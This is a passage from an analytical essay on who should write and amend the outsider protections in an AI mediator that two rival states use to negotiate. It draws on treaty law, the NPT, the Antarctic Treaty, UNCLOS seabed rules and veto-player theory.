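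Expertise also does not give a panel authority to make concessions. Experts could tell A and B that C's hospitals need repair services as well as chips, and estimate how many patients a cut would affect. But they could not accept the cut on C's behalf in exchange for money. A panel is therefore better suited to finding harms that governments have missed than to consenting to them.

A court can give binding answers, but only under rules that somebody else has written. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, which neither the United States nor China does in general. A and B could accept it for the mediator alone, in the treaty that sets the mediator up. C could then ask the court whether rented computing power counts as "supply". The judges would probably be fairly independent. Eric Posner and Miguel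 de Figueiredo found in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005) that judges favoured their own state about 90% of the time, but at most two of the court's 15 judges could come from A and B.

Ordinary ICJ proceedings would be too slow for disputes over a mediator that can redraft a treaty in minutes. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the court for an advisory opinion on states' duties concerning climate change, and the court answered in July 2025. It can issue interim orders faster. In January 2024 it ruled on South Africa's request for measures against Israel after four weeks. A rule that suspended the disputed term until the court decided would reduce the harm that delay does to C, though A and B would dislike it.

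These bodies could share the work. The Assembly might elect a small standing council, as it appointed the scientific panel, and the council could see drafts in confidence, take advice from experts and refer disputes over wording to a court. Because it was elected, the council would have a better claim to speak for outsiders than a self-selected coalition, and it could work faster than the Assembly. A and B would still have an incentive to influence its members, and states with enough votes to carry other Assembly decisions could also decide the election.

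### People without a government to speak for them

Every candidate except the expert panel depends mainly on governments, and some of the people most exposed to a deal have no government that would speak for them. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips but has had no seat in the Assembly since 1971, when members gave China's seat to Beijing. A real chip deal between the United States and China might affect Taiwan more than it affects any UN member.

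East Timor shows what can happen to a people without a state. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed to share the oil and gas under the sea between Australia and East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. The East Timorese had no part in the treaty and could not bring a case to the ICJ, because only states can. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia on their behalf in 1991. Four years later the court recognised their right to self-determination but declined to decide the case, because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. No AI was involved, but an AI mediator that looked for terms acceptable to both governments might well have proposed the same treaty.

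Minorities inside a recognised state face a related danger. C's government might agree in writing to a deeper cut in exchange for money, then take the lost chips from hospitals in a region whose people it dislikes. Treating C's signature as the consent of everyone in C would hide this. A partial remedy could follow the model of the Arctic Council, a forum of eight states in which six organisations of Indigenous peoples are permanent participants, with a right to full consultation but no vote. A similar arrangement for the mediator would let minorities warn others about a deal, but not stop it.

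Future people cannot even give a warning. A chip deal may last only a few years, but a deal that diverts a river or permits seabed mining could affect people for centuries. Some countries have appointed officials to represent future people. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, but those generations could not object when parliament folded the office into that of a general ombudsman, starting in 2012.

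The rivals' self-interest also gives the least help to future people and powerless minorities. A and B gain legitimacy by winning over those who could otherwise resist their agreements, and these groups can't resist. If the protections are to cover them, the text must name their interests. It should also limit what a government can waive. C could agree to receive fewer chips, for example, but the mediator could not draft a deal that left a people without water, even if a government consented.

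## What happens if the rival states write and amend the protections?

In the simplest arrangement, A and B alone write the protections when they set up the mediator, and they can change any of them whenever both agree. The outsiders have no vote, so nobody has to decide who speaks for them.

This arrangement would probably keep A and B participating. Because each has complete control, a government that would never submit to a council of foreigners might accept the protections. Two governments can also act fast. If firms began selling a new kind of computing hardware that the chip protection didn't cover, A and B could add it to the list in a week, whereas the General Assembly needed 11 months to agree on the terms of its AI panel.

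The most serious argument for letting A and B write and amend the protections is that power over the text should match the power to leave. A and B can leave the mediator and use their own AI, and C cannot stop them. Suppose again that the chip protection has about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years if A and B hold the amending power. If outsiders held it instead, A and B could not remove the protection, but one of them might leave. If C puts the chance of a departure at three in ten each year, the mediator has only about a one-in-six chance of lasting five years, and C should prefer to let A and B keep the power. These numbers are invented, and a low enough chance of departure would reverse the result. But C shouldn't assume that taking the amending power away from the rivals would make it safer.

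The weakness is still that A and B will agree to amend a protection when it blocks a deal they both want. So much depends on whether they can give C reason to think that they won't, or that C will have time to prepare if they do.

### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

The closest AI proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs, restrict some research and monitor AI chips. The draft contains no mediator, so it is only an analogy. The states in a position like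 C's are those that would join the coalition without a seat on its governing body and those that would stay out.

That body is an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. It may admit others, but MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just those two. To amend the agreement, the Council sends all the parties a proposal with its reasons and expected effects. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. An amendment takes effect as soon as every Council member agrees, with no waiting period or ratification by anyone else. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but their text lets the two Council members amend the agreement without support from any other party.

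A technical body, whose head the Council appoints for four years, proposes smaller changes to definitions and safeguards, and each Council member can veto them. When waiting would create a security risk, the head can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A mediator could use a similar rule. If someone noticed that the chip protection omitted repair services, a technical body could add them the same day, but either A or B could let the addition lapse after 30 days by withholding approval.

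The Council would also hold a review conference every three years and invite all the parties, but only the Council could act on what they said.

Scher and colleagues want few states to hold the amending power because this makes the agreement more responsive and flexible. They add that the rules should reflect the fact that no AI agreement could work without the United States and China. They also expect the need for consensus to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This last argument suits their draft better than it would suit a mediator. Each rival benefits when a limit on training restrains the other, so each has a reason to refuse if the other wants to loosen the limit. Neither has the same reason to defend the chip protection, which restrains both rivals for C's benefit.

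The rest of the draft gives the two Council members considerable power over everyone else. A medium-sized training run in any member state would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a university in C training a language model of that size would have to satisfy two foreign governments. States outside the agreement could not own AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Any party could use force as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence.

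The conditions on the use of force come closest to protections for outsiders. Force must be proportionate and must not be used to take territory, and the state that uses it must publicly explain why. But the Council decides by consensus whether a state has met these conditions, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The two could also agree to delete the conditions. These weaknesses may be worth accepting if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, but a state without a seat would still have little assurance that the terms it joined under would last.

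Scher and colleagues say their Council emulates the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That board belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), not the treaty, and has 35 members, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

### What treaty law offers a state that signed nothing

A and B would probably set up the mediator by treaty. Articles 34 to 38 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* contain rules about states that are not parties to a treaty. China has joined the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

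The general rule, in Article 34, is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Under Article 35, an obligation arises only if the third state expressly accepts it in writing, so A and B could not order C to police the resale of chips. These rules do not protect C from the original chip deal, in which A and B agree to stop selling chips to C. That deal imposes no obligation on C and takes away no legal right, because C never had a right to buy the chips.

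Rights are easier to create. Under Article 36, C gains a right if A and B intend to give it one, whether to C alone, to a group that includes C or to all states, and if C assents. The law presumes assent unless there is some sign otherwise. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may also come to bind outsiders as customary law, which usually requires wide acceptance by other states.

The important rule for a protection that A and B can amend is Article 37(2), which bars them from revoking or modifying a third state's right without that state's consent "if it is established that the right was intended not to be revocable". C therefore has to show that A and B intended the right to be irrevocable, and if it can't, they can take the right away without its consent.

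The rule was nearly the opposite. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the UN, explains how the text developed in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the convention is based. In 1964 the Commission had proposed that parties could not revoke a third state's right without its consent unless the treaty showed that they had meant it to be revocable. Some governments objected that this gave outsiders a veto. The Commission worried that states might stop granting such rights, for example to navigate international waterways, if they feared losing their own freedom of action. It also wanted the rights to be reasonably firm, and it noted that parties who wished to keep the power to revoke could say so. It eventually put the burden on the outsider to show that the right was meant to be irrevocable without its consent.

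According to the International Law Commission, an outsider would normally prove that a right is irrevocable from the terms or nature of the provision, or from an understanding with the parties. It must also show that they meant to give it a right at all, since many treaties benefit other states without giving them any claim. The chip protection from the invented case would probably fail here, because it only instructs the mediator and mentions no right. A and B could write it differently:

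> Each non-party state has the right that the mediator not propose, draft or help complete any term that would cut that state's yearly supply of computing hardware for civilian use by more than a quarter. States A and B may not revoke or narrow this right for any state without that state's written consent.

C would be wise to accept this in writing at once, because the Commission thought the parties should be free to revoke a right until the outsider had assented to it.

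Small states have occasionally won such arguments. After the First World War, France claimed that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the old customs-free zones on its border with Switzerland. Switzerland hadn't signed the treaty and had accepted the relevant article only with reservations that preserved the zones. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ, held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it.

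The redrafted protection still has gaps. A and B could make the chip deal without the mediator, or jointly adopt a narrower reading of "civilian use". C would also need a court with jurisdiction over A and B. Article 36 covers only states, so a people inside B without a government of its own would need some other protection.

### How other states changed the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known treaty that two rivals drafted together and then offered to everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which they had set up by agreement in 1961, according to a State Department history. In 1965 each submitted its own draft, and they disagreed mainly about whether America's allies could share control of nuclear weapons.

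According to ACDA (2025), a declassified history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the committee's eight non-aligned members also asked in September 1965 for a treaty coupled with, or followed by, real steps to end the arms race and reduce nuclear stocks. The General Assembly then passed a resolution calling for an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Both superpowers supported the resolution, but neither endorsed linking the treaty to disarmament.

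Meanwhile, the Americans were settling some questions before other states could discuss them. According to ACDA, the agency's director wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons, except in defence, against parties that had none. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the idea, and the agency did not press it. American diplomats also persuaded Britain not to put forward its own draft.

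According to the United Nations yearbook for 1967, the two superpowers submitted separate but identical drafts on 24 August, replacing their earlier ones. India's delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that the drafts should help it negotiate an acceptable treaty, implying that they were not yet acceptable. Mexico's delegate congratulated the two powers before the committee, and in September he proposed several new articles. The superpowers revised their text in January, March and May 1968.

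| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Text adopted, June 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Article left blank | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Disarmament | No article | Duty to negotiate in good faith (Article VI) |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | No article | Access to their benefits (Article V) |
| Regional nuclear-free zones | No article | States keep the right to create them (Article VII) |
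| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a decision by the parties |
| Reviews | One, after five years | Further reviews every five years if a majority asks |
| Amendments | Bind every party once enough have ratified | Bind only the parties that ratify them |

A table of corresponding articles that the United Nations circulated in 1968 confirms that Articles V, VI and VII of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no counterpart in the 1967 drafts. Not every change favoured the non-nuclear states, since the inspections applied only to them. Article VI set no deadline for disarmament, and the non-nuclear states received a Security Council resolution about assistance to victims instead of a promise that nuclear powers would not attack them. The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, but India never signed it.

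The superpowers probably made these concessions because they needed other states to sign. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have achieved little without West Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden, all of which could have built them. But A and B can set up a mediator without anyone else's signature. C would have bargaining power only over deals that need its cooperation, such as the chip deal.

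The amendment rule, Article VIII, protects the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) by giving each of them a veto. A majority of the 191 parties, at least 96, must approve any amendment, including all five nuclear powers and every party then on the IAEA's board. The same states must ratify the amendment before it takes effect for anyone. One nuclear power can therefore block a deadline for disarmament that the other 190 parties want. Scher and colleagues point out that the treaty has never been amended.

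The nuclear powers cannot amend the treaty by themselves either. Even if all five agreed to weaken Article VI, they would need the agreement of most other parties, and the change would bind only the states that ratified it. The revision of January 1968 gave every other party the kind of control that A and B want. This is close to the default rule in Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, under which all parties to a multilateral treaty may help decide on an amendment and those that don't accept it are not bound. The MIRI draft departs from that default and gives other parties less say than the superpowers' first text of 1967, which required a majority of them to agree. The NPT's wide acceptance is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a text that two rivals could amend alone.

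The later history of the NPT also suggests that reviews can achieve only so much. In 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended, the parties extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear states got stronger reviews and a set of disarmament principles in return, but they gave up their best chance to bargain. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

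### How the Antarctic Treaty absorbed its critics

The Antarctic Treaty is a looser analogy, because 12 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made it in 1959. Any UN member may join, but only the consultative parties, which are the original 12 and members that do substantial research in Antarctica, can take part in decisions. Under Article XII, they can amend the treaty by unanimous agreement. Any other member that doesn't ratify an amendment within two years of its entry into force counts as having withdrawn from the treaty. Some members of the International Law Commission cited the treaty in the 1960s as one that created rights and duties for the whole world, but the Commission declined to adopt a rule on such treaties.

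Many states outside the treaty objected to a small club running a continent. In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised the matter in the General Assembly, soon after the consultative parties had begun to negotiate rules for mining. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda put Antarctica on the Assembly's agenda in 1983. The first resolution, which asked for a study, passed without a vote. From 1985 the critics passed resolutions that the treaty's members opposed, though most members refused to take part in the votes. The Assembly asked the members to suspend the mining talks and to exclude South Africa, then under apartheid, from their meetings.

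The consultative parties admitted more states but never accepted UN control. India, which had tried to bring Antarctica before the UN in 1956, joined the treaty in August 1983, and both India and Brazil became consultative parties that September. China and Uruguay followed in 1985. The number of consultative parties rose from 14 at the start of 1983 to 26 at the end of 1990. Because amendments need unanimity, each new consultative party gained a veto over them. From 1983 the consultative parties also let other treaty members attend their meetings as observers.

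It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the end of the dispute. India and Brazil gained consultative status shortly before the Assembly's first debate, so the resolutions cannot explain their admission, though the threat of a debate might. In 1991 the consultative parties gave up on mining and signed a protocol banning it. South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994, and later that year the Assembly went back to adopting its Antarctic resolutions without a vote. By then the critics had obtained much of what they wanted, regardless of who held the votes.

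A and B could copy the method by offering their most influential critics a share of the amending power. They would give up some of their own freedom to amend, and C might not benefit. Consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty required research that most poor countries could not afford, and Malaysia itself did not join the treaty until 2011. If A and B admitted a large state that resells chips and left C out, C would lose an ally that had been complaining on its behalf.

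### When C could still rely on the protections

If A and B admit nobody else and keep the amending power to themselves, they could still promise to publish every proposed amendment with their reasons. This would go further than the MIRI draft, which requires its Council to send proposals and reasons only to the parties, so a state in C's position outside the agreement might never see them. Publication would be a small burden on A and B and would meet part of Buchanan and Keohane's standard. They would also have to explain in public why C should lose nine tenths of its chips. But public criticism doesn't deter some governments, and A and B could say that the change was needed for security. Regular reviews would give outsiders an occasion to complain together, but would probably add little else if A and B could ignore the complaints without consequence.

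A notice period gives C time to plan. If no amendment that weakens a protection could take effect for two years, C would keep at least 75,000 chips a year during that time, or 150,000 in all, compared with 20,000 under the original deal. The delay might be enough for C to stockpile chips or make other arrangements, though not to build a chip industry. The notice period must also apply to changes in the notice period itself, because A and B could otherwise abolish it one day and amend the protection the next. Emergency changes need a similar limit, such as allowing a technical body to strengthen a protection at once but not to weaken it.

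Advance notice helps when outsiders can avoid a deal's harm if they have time. It does much less for farmers whose river A and B intend to divert, since they could not replace the river even with two years' warning. For harms of that kind, A and B would need to make the right irrevocable at the start, as Article 37(2) allows. They would still have control, but they would share the amending power, since each outsider could veto changes to its own protection.

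A and B could limit this to a short list of severe harms and keep the power to amend everything else. They would probably be most willing to do so when they set up the mediator, before either knows which deals it will want. Once they have agreed on the chip deal, they can easily see what they would lose by giving C an irrevocable right, so they are unlikely to offer one.

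## What happens if outsiders write and amend the protections?

If A and B won't give outsiders irrevocable rights, the outsiders could ask for control of the whole text instead. Suppose the outside states elect a council, which writes the protections and can change any of them by its own vote. A and B may comment on a proposed change but cannot block it.

C would have much less to fear from amendments. When the mediator refused to draft the chip deal, A and B could not quietly raise the limit on cuts from a quarter to nine tenths. They would have to ask the council, so C would learn of the deal before they signed it and could demand something in return.

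The text would probably also cover more of the harms that matter, such as the loss of repair services, because the states that would suffer these harms would write it. Those states have the most reason to notice when the list omits a new kind of hardware, even if their council takes months to add it.

The outsiders will not always agree, though. A and B could offer most council members extra chips in return for permission to cut off C, and a majority might accept. The council would therefore need a rule against weakening a state's protection without that state's consent.

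A and B lose control under this arrangement, and their only sure defence is to leave.

### How far outsiders could push

The council can demand only protections that leave each rival better off with the mediator than if it left. Each protection the council adds or tightens rules out some deals that A and B would have liked, which makes the mediator less useful to them. A's own AI, which it would use if it left, stays as good as before, so with enough protections A does better by leaving. The arrangement ends if either rival leaves, so the council has to stop before it drives either one away.

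A's own AI is an imperfect substitute, because B would suspect any treaty it drafted. But A and B could abandon the shared mediator together. Goldstein and Salib point out that copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so if the two governments hold the trained model's files, they could run a second copy without the protections. The copy would draft just as well, and they would have little reason to trust it less. They would lose only the gain in legitimacy. The council could then demand only about as much as the outsiders' acceptance is worth to A and B, which is very little when the two can carry out an agreement alone.

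A and B could also keep the mediator for harmless agreements and draft the chip deal on the copy. The treaty that sets up the mediator could forbid this by requiring A and B to submit every agreement on certain subjects to it. But the two governments would accept a restriction on themselves less readily than one on software.

The council cannot see exactly how much A and B will tolerate, and A has reason to threaten to leave long before it would actually do so. If the council believes every threat, it will end up with weak protections, but it will lose the mediator if it ignores a sincere one. The council's members also have different amounts at stake. A state that buys few chips might risk a breakdown over a principle, even though the breakdown would hurt C.

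### The rules for mining the deep seabed

The closest historical case is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which more than 150 states negotiated and which was adopted in 1982. Most of it deals with matters such as navigation and fishing, but Part XI covers the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, where lumps of rock contain nickel, copper and cobalt. It treats these minerals as the common heritage of mankind and sets up an International Seabed Authority to license mining.

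Only a few industrial countries had the money and technology to mine, but developing countries had the majority at the conference. The developing countries were roughly in the position of the outsiders, and the industrial countries were roughly in the position of A and B. This is only an analogy, because both groups took part in the negotiations and could join the treaty.

Article 155, as the United Nations published it, provided for a Review Conference 15 years after commercial mining began. The conference would first try to agree on changes to the mining system by consensus. If it had not succeeded after five years, three quarters of the parties could adopt amendments during the next 12 months. The amendments would bind every party, including those that had voted against them, one year after three quarters had ratified them. The United Nations now counts 172 parties, so under this rule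 129 could bind the other 43.

The article limited this power. No such amendment could take effect until about 20 years after the first commercial mining. The conference had to preserve certain principles, including the common heritage and the prevention of monopolies. Its amendments could not affect rights under existing mining contracts.

The convention also had an ordinary procedure for amending the mining rules, which required consensus in the Authority's 36-member Council, so a single formal objection could stop an amendment. The United States would probably have held a Council seat under the 1982 text as the largest consumer of the metals, so it could have blocked any amendment there. The Review Conference gave the majority a way around that veto. Some delegations proposed that the conference's amendments take effect only if every party ratified them, according to a United Nations record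 of the debate, but the final text kept the three-quarters rule.

President Ronald Reagan said in January 1982 that the United States would join the convention only if amendments needed the approval of the participating states, including, in the American case, the consent of the Senate (Reagan Library, 1982). The conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and the Soviet Union abstained.

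In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. His second statement, also in the Reagan Library, lists five problems with the mining rules. One is the amendment procedure, which he called "clearly incompatible with the United States approach to such treaties".

For 12 years the industrial countries mostly stayed out. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) counted 61 ratifications by that July, all but one from developing countries. The convention was about to enter into force without most of the states that could mine the seabed or pay for the Authority. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General had begun informal talks in 1990 to address the industrial countries' objections. The talks led to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.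 The table compares the agreement's main changes with Reagan's five objections.

| Objection in July 1982 | Position after the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| The rules would deter mining | No production limits, and no duty to fund a mine for the Authority's own mining company |
| The United States had no fair role in decisions | A Council seat for the largest economy, and blocking power for groups of states |
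| Amendments could bind the United States without its approval | No Review Conference under Article 155, so amendments must go through the Council |
| Miners had to transfer private technology, and national liberation movements might share in the benefits | No forced transfer, while rules on sharing benefits still need consensus in the Council |
| Future miners had no assured access | A plan that the Authority's experts recommend goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, with a majority in every group, reject it |

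The agreement calls these groups chambers. Three of them have four Council seats each: one for large consumers or importers of the metals, one for large investors in seabed mining and one for large exporters. The developing states in the remaining seats vote as a fourth chamber. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a question of substance, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three states in a chamber of four can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want.

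The agreement handled amendments differently. Under Article 316 of the convention, an amendment to the mining rules still binds every party once three quarters have ratified it. But the Council must first adopt it by consensus, and the agreement offers a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force. That was the United States, which would keep its claim to the seat even if another economy overtook it. If the United States joined, it could block any such amendment before the other parties could ratify it. This would give it control in practice, though through a diplomat's veto rather than the Senate consent Reagan had asked for.

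The developing countries also kept two safeguards. Amendments must still preserve the principles in Article 155, and Article 311 of the convention separately forbids changes to the common heritage principle.

It is hard to say how much the amendment rule mattered by itself, because the agreement had changed everything on Reagan's list by the time Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined between 1994 and 1997. Reagan's motives are also in dispute. *The 1994 Agreement explicitly dealt with and resolved concerns U.S. had*, a page on UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about ratification, quotes the claim that the agreement overcame all his objections to the mining rules. *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposes the treaty, cites his diary for 29 June 1982, in which he wrote that he had decided not to sign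 even if the mining rules were removed. If the diary is a fair guide, a better amendment rule would not have won his signature, although he publicly praised most of the rest of the convention ten days later.

The United States has still not joined. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent both texts to the Senate, which has never voted on them. Approval requires a two-thirds vote, and in 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to block it. Removing the objection about amendments therefore did not by itself lead the United States to join, whatever part that objection had played in 1982.

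The United States also had an unusually good exit option. Reagan announced in 1983 that the country would follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, so it could enjoy many of their benefits without joining. Congress had already passed a law in 1980 for licensing American seabed miners. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under that law, including for the international seabed. The majority's power to write rules for that seabed did not let it make the United States ask the Authority for permission to mine there.

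### Can a mediator have duties to people outside the room?

Outsiders with the power to amend the protections would decide how the mediator treats A and B, which might make it a worse mediator. Two American scholars argued over a similar question in 1981. *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981) examined the mediation of disputes over a dam in Washington State, a power station in Massachusetts and a water project near Denver. None of the mediators seemed very concerned about how a settlement would affect groups outside the talks. For example, the power station's switch from oil to coal might worsen acid rain across the northeastern states, and Denver's water users had no chance to choose a representative.

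Susskind concluded that environmental mediators should consider the interests of people whom nobody at the table represents. He also wanted them to consider whether the parties have missed joint gains, what long-term or spillover effects a settlement will have and what precedent it will set. He admitted that a mediator who intervened on these grounds might find it hard to appear neutral and keep the parties' trust. He doubted that licensing would hold mediators to these duties and preferred to attach mediators to courts or public agencies, with their responsibilities written into law. Two rival states have no such authority above them, so a council of outsiders would have to take its place.

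Stulberg (1981) replied in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* that neutrality defines the mediator's job. Parties tell a neutral mediator things they would hide from one with an aim of its own, such as which terms they might ultimately accept. In Stulberg's view, a mediator "cannot deal with absent parties" because the mediator does not know who they are, what they would have said or what matters most to them.

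A mediator may still press the parties to think about outsiders who could block their agreement. This would help C if its customs officers could undermine the chip deal, but it would not help farmers who cannot stop A and B from diverting their river. If the parties insist on something immoral, the mediator may withdraw, though Stulberg regards this as a personal moral decision and not part of the mediator's role. If a dispute needs someone to protect the public interest, he would use a different procedure.

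Written protections answer part of this objection. A and B know the rules before they begin, and the mediator does not have to guess what C wants if C has helped write them. Stulberg accepts that a mediator can announce such limits at the start and let the parties decide whether to go ahead, though he would not call the service mediation.

His point about confidences is harder to answer. If the council could add a rule requiring the mediator to warn C whenever a draft affects C's supply, A would have reason to stop telling the mediator what it might concede, even if the council never added the rule. A and B would probably insist that the council have no power over confidentiality.

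Looking back on more than 20 years of environmental mediation in *Building Consensus*, Susskind still listed it as an open question whether fairness requires proxies for absent parties, such as future generations.

### The UN's rule on amnesties

UN envoys already mediate under a rule that the parties cannot change. Since 1999, the UN Secretary-General's guidelines have barred envoys from endorsing an amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The rule helps victims, who seldom have a seat at peace talks. It is only an analogy to outsider protections in an AI mediator, because UN officials rather than victims wrote it and human envoys apply it.

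A difficult case came almost at once, in July 1999, when Sierra Leone's government signed a peace agreement in Lomé, Togo, with the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel group whose fighters had killed and mutilated civilians. Article IX pardoned the group's leader, Foday Sankoh, and all combatants. The UN's envoy, Francis Okelo, signed as one of several guarantors. On Secretary-General Kofi Annan's instructions, he added a reservation that the UN did not understand the amnesty to cover genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or other serious violations of humanitarian law.

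The reservation did not stop the agreement or remove Article IX, because the rule restricted the UN, not the two sides. But the reservation was useful after fighting resumed in 2000, when the UN Security Council recalled it in asking for a special court. In 2004 that court's judges held that the amnesty did not prevent them from trying people for international crimes.

A shared mediator could follow the same model. It would draft the chip deal if A and B insisted, but attach a public statement that the deal breaks the protection for C. This would protect C less than a refusal would, but it would give A and B less reason to leave while still reducing the legitimacy they gain.

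If the amnesty rule drove parties away from the UN, those with the most to fear from prosecution should be the first to leave, and they can often find another mediator. Even at Lomé, Togo's president led the talks on behalf of West Africa's regional organisation, and the UN was one of several bodies taking part. In 2011 the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab monarchies, brokered a deal under which Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, gave up power in return for immunity. The UN's human rights chief objected to any amnesty for serious crimes, but Yemen's parliament gave Saleh complete immunity in January 2012.

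Saleh had other reasons to deal with the Gulf monarchies, which had money and influence in Yemen, and a UN envoy helped negotiate how the transition would work. Yemen therefore shows that other mediators can offer terms that the UN's rule forbids it to endorse, but not that Saleh chose them for that reason. Parties who avoid the UN because of its rule are unlikely to announce it, so a party's choice of mediator alone is weak evidence either way.

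### Limits that might reassure the rivals

A's greatest worry is probably an amendment it cannot foresee. The treaty could reduce this worry by fixing a closed list of interests, such as computing hardware, river water and fish stocks, and a range for each. Suppose the council could set the limit on cuts to C's chips anywhere between a tenth and a half. At the strictest setting, a tenth, A and B would have to license 80,000 chips a year for C, compared with 65,000 when the limit is a quarter. A could work out this worst case before it joined, although the council could still choose it over A's objection.

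A closed list would go out of date. If C's hospitals came to rely on AI services run from abroad, a protection for hardware might no longer help them, and the council could not add a new one. The treaty could instead cap additions at, say, one new interest every five years. That would let the protections adapt, but A would not know what the next addition might be. A cap would reassure A more if the treaty also named subjects that the council could never add, such as military bases and the mediator's rules on confidentiality.

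New protections might also apply only to later agreements, much as Article 155 protected existing mining contracts. A and B could then sign a long-term agreement without fearing that the council would upset it the following year. But they would have an incentive to rush through harmful deals before a new protection took effect.

The seabed case gives some reason to doubt that such limits would be enough. Article 155 combined a long delay, a three-quarters rule, fixed principles and security for existing contracts, and Reagan still rejected it. But Article 155 left the content of future amendments fairly open, so a closed list with fixed ranges might do better.

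Somebody would still have to decide what goes on the list. If the outsiders choose it alone, A and B can refuse to join, as the United States did in 1982. If A and B must approve it, they share the power to write it, and the outsiders can amend the protections only within limits that A and B have accepted.

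## How do vetoes and voting thresholds decide which changes can pass?

Once the rivals and the outsiders share the amending power, the rules must set how many of them have to agree to a change and what happens if they can't agree. How much a veto protects C depends on what C gets when it blocks a change.

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. A president who must sign every law is a veto player, and so is each of the five nuclear powers when the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty want to amend it. The changes that can pass are those that every veto player would accept in place of the present rule.

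### An example with three players

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures the strength of the chip protection. At 0 there is no protection, and at 10 the mediator may not draft any deal that reduces an outsider's supply. The protection is now at 4. A wants 1, because a token protection restricts it little and may win some legitimacy. B wants 3. The outsiders, who act together for now, want 8. Each player prefers whichever of two levels is closer to the one it wants.

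A would accept any cut. B is one point away from what it wants, so it accepts only levels between 2 and 4. The outsiders accept only increases.

| Who must agree | What can replace 4 |
|---|---|
| A and B | A cut to between 2 and 4 |
| The outsiders alone | An increase, which they would take to 8 |
| A, B and the outsiders (joint consent) | Nothing |

Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player never makes more changes possible. In this example, giving the outsiders a veto alongside A and B rules out every change that A and B could have made.

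If A and B amend alone, they will probably settle between 2 and 3, since both prefer 3 to anything higher. The result within that range depends on who makes the offer. If A can propose a level that B must take or leave, A will choose one just above 2, whereas B would propose 3. *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter, explains that precise predictions generally require knowing who proposes and who responds. If A and B asked the mediator to suggest amendments, it would gain some of this influence over the result.

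Joint consent locks any level from 1 to 8, because the outsiders would veto a cut and A would veto an increase. When A and B amend alone, only levels from 1 to 3 are locked. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (Tsebelis, 2025) calls such a locked range the core of a constitution. Adding a condition for amendment can enlarge the core but never shrink it, while adding an alternative way to amend can shrink the core but never enlarge it.

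Now suppose that C's hospitals stop buying chips and rent AI services from data centres in A instead. The text hasn't changed, but it covers only hardware, so the protection's real level falls to 0. All three players would now like to raise it. The outsiders would accept any level, and B would accept anything below 6. A would accept only levels below 2, because 2 is as far from the 1 it wants as 0 is. Joint consent can therefore restore the protection only to a level below 2. If the three settle on 1.5, it will stay there, because that level is inside the locked range.

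The outsiders' veto doesn't help them here, because refusing A's offer leaves them with nothing. The veto protects them from deliberate cuts but not from events that make the text useless. Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" is a better general term than "status quo", and it fits better here because C's bargaining position depends on what happens to its hospitals without an agreement, whatever the old text says.

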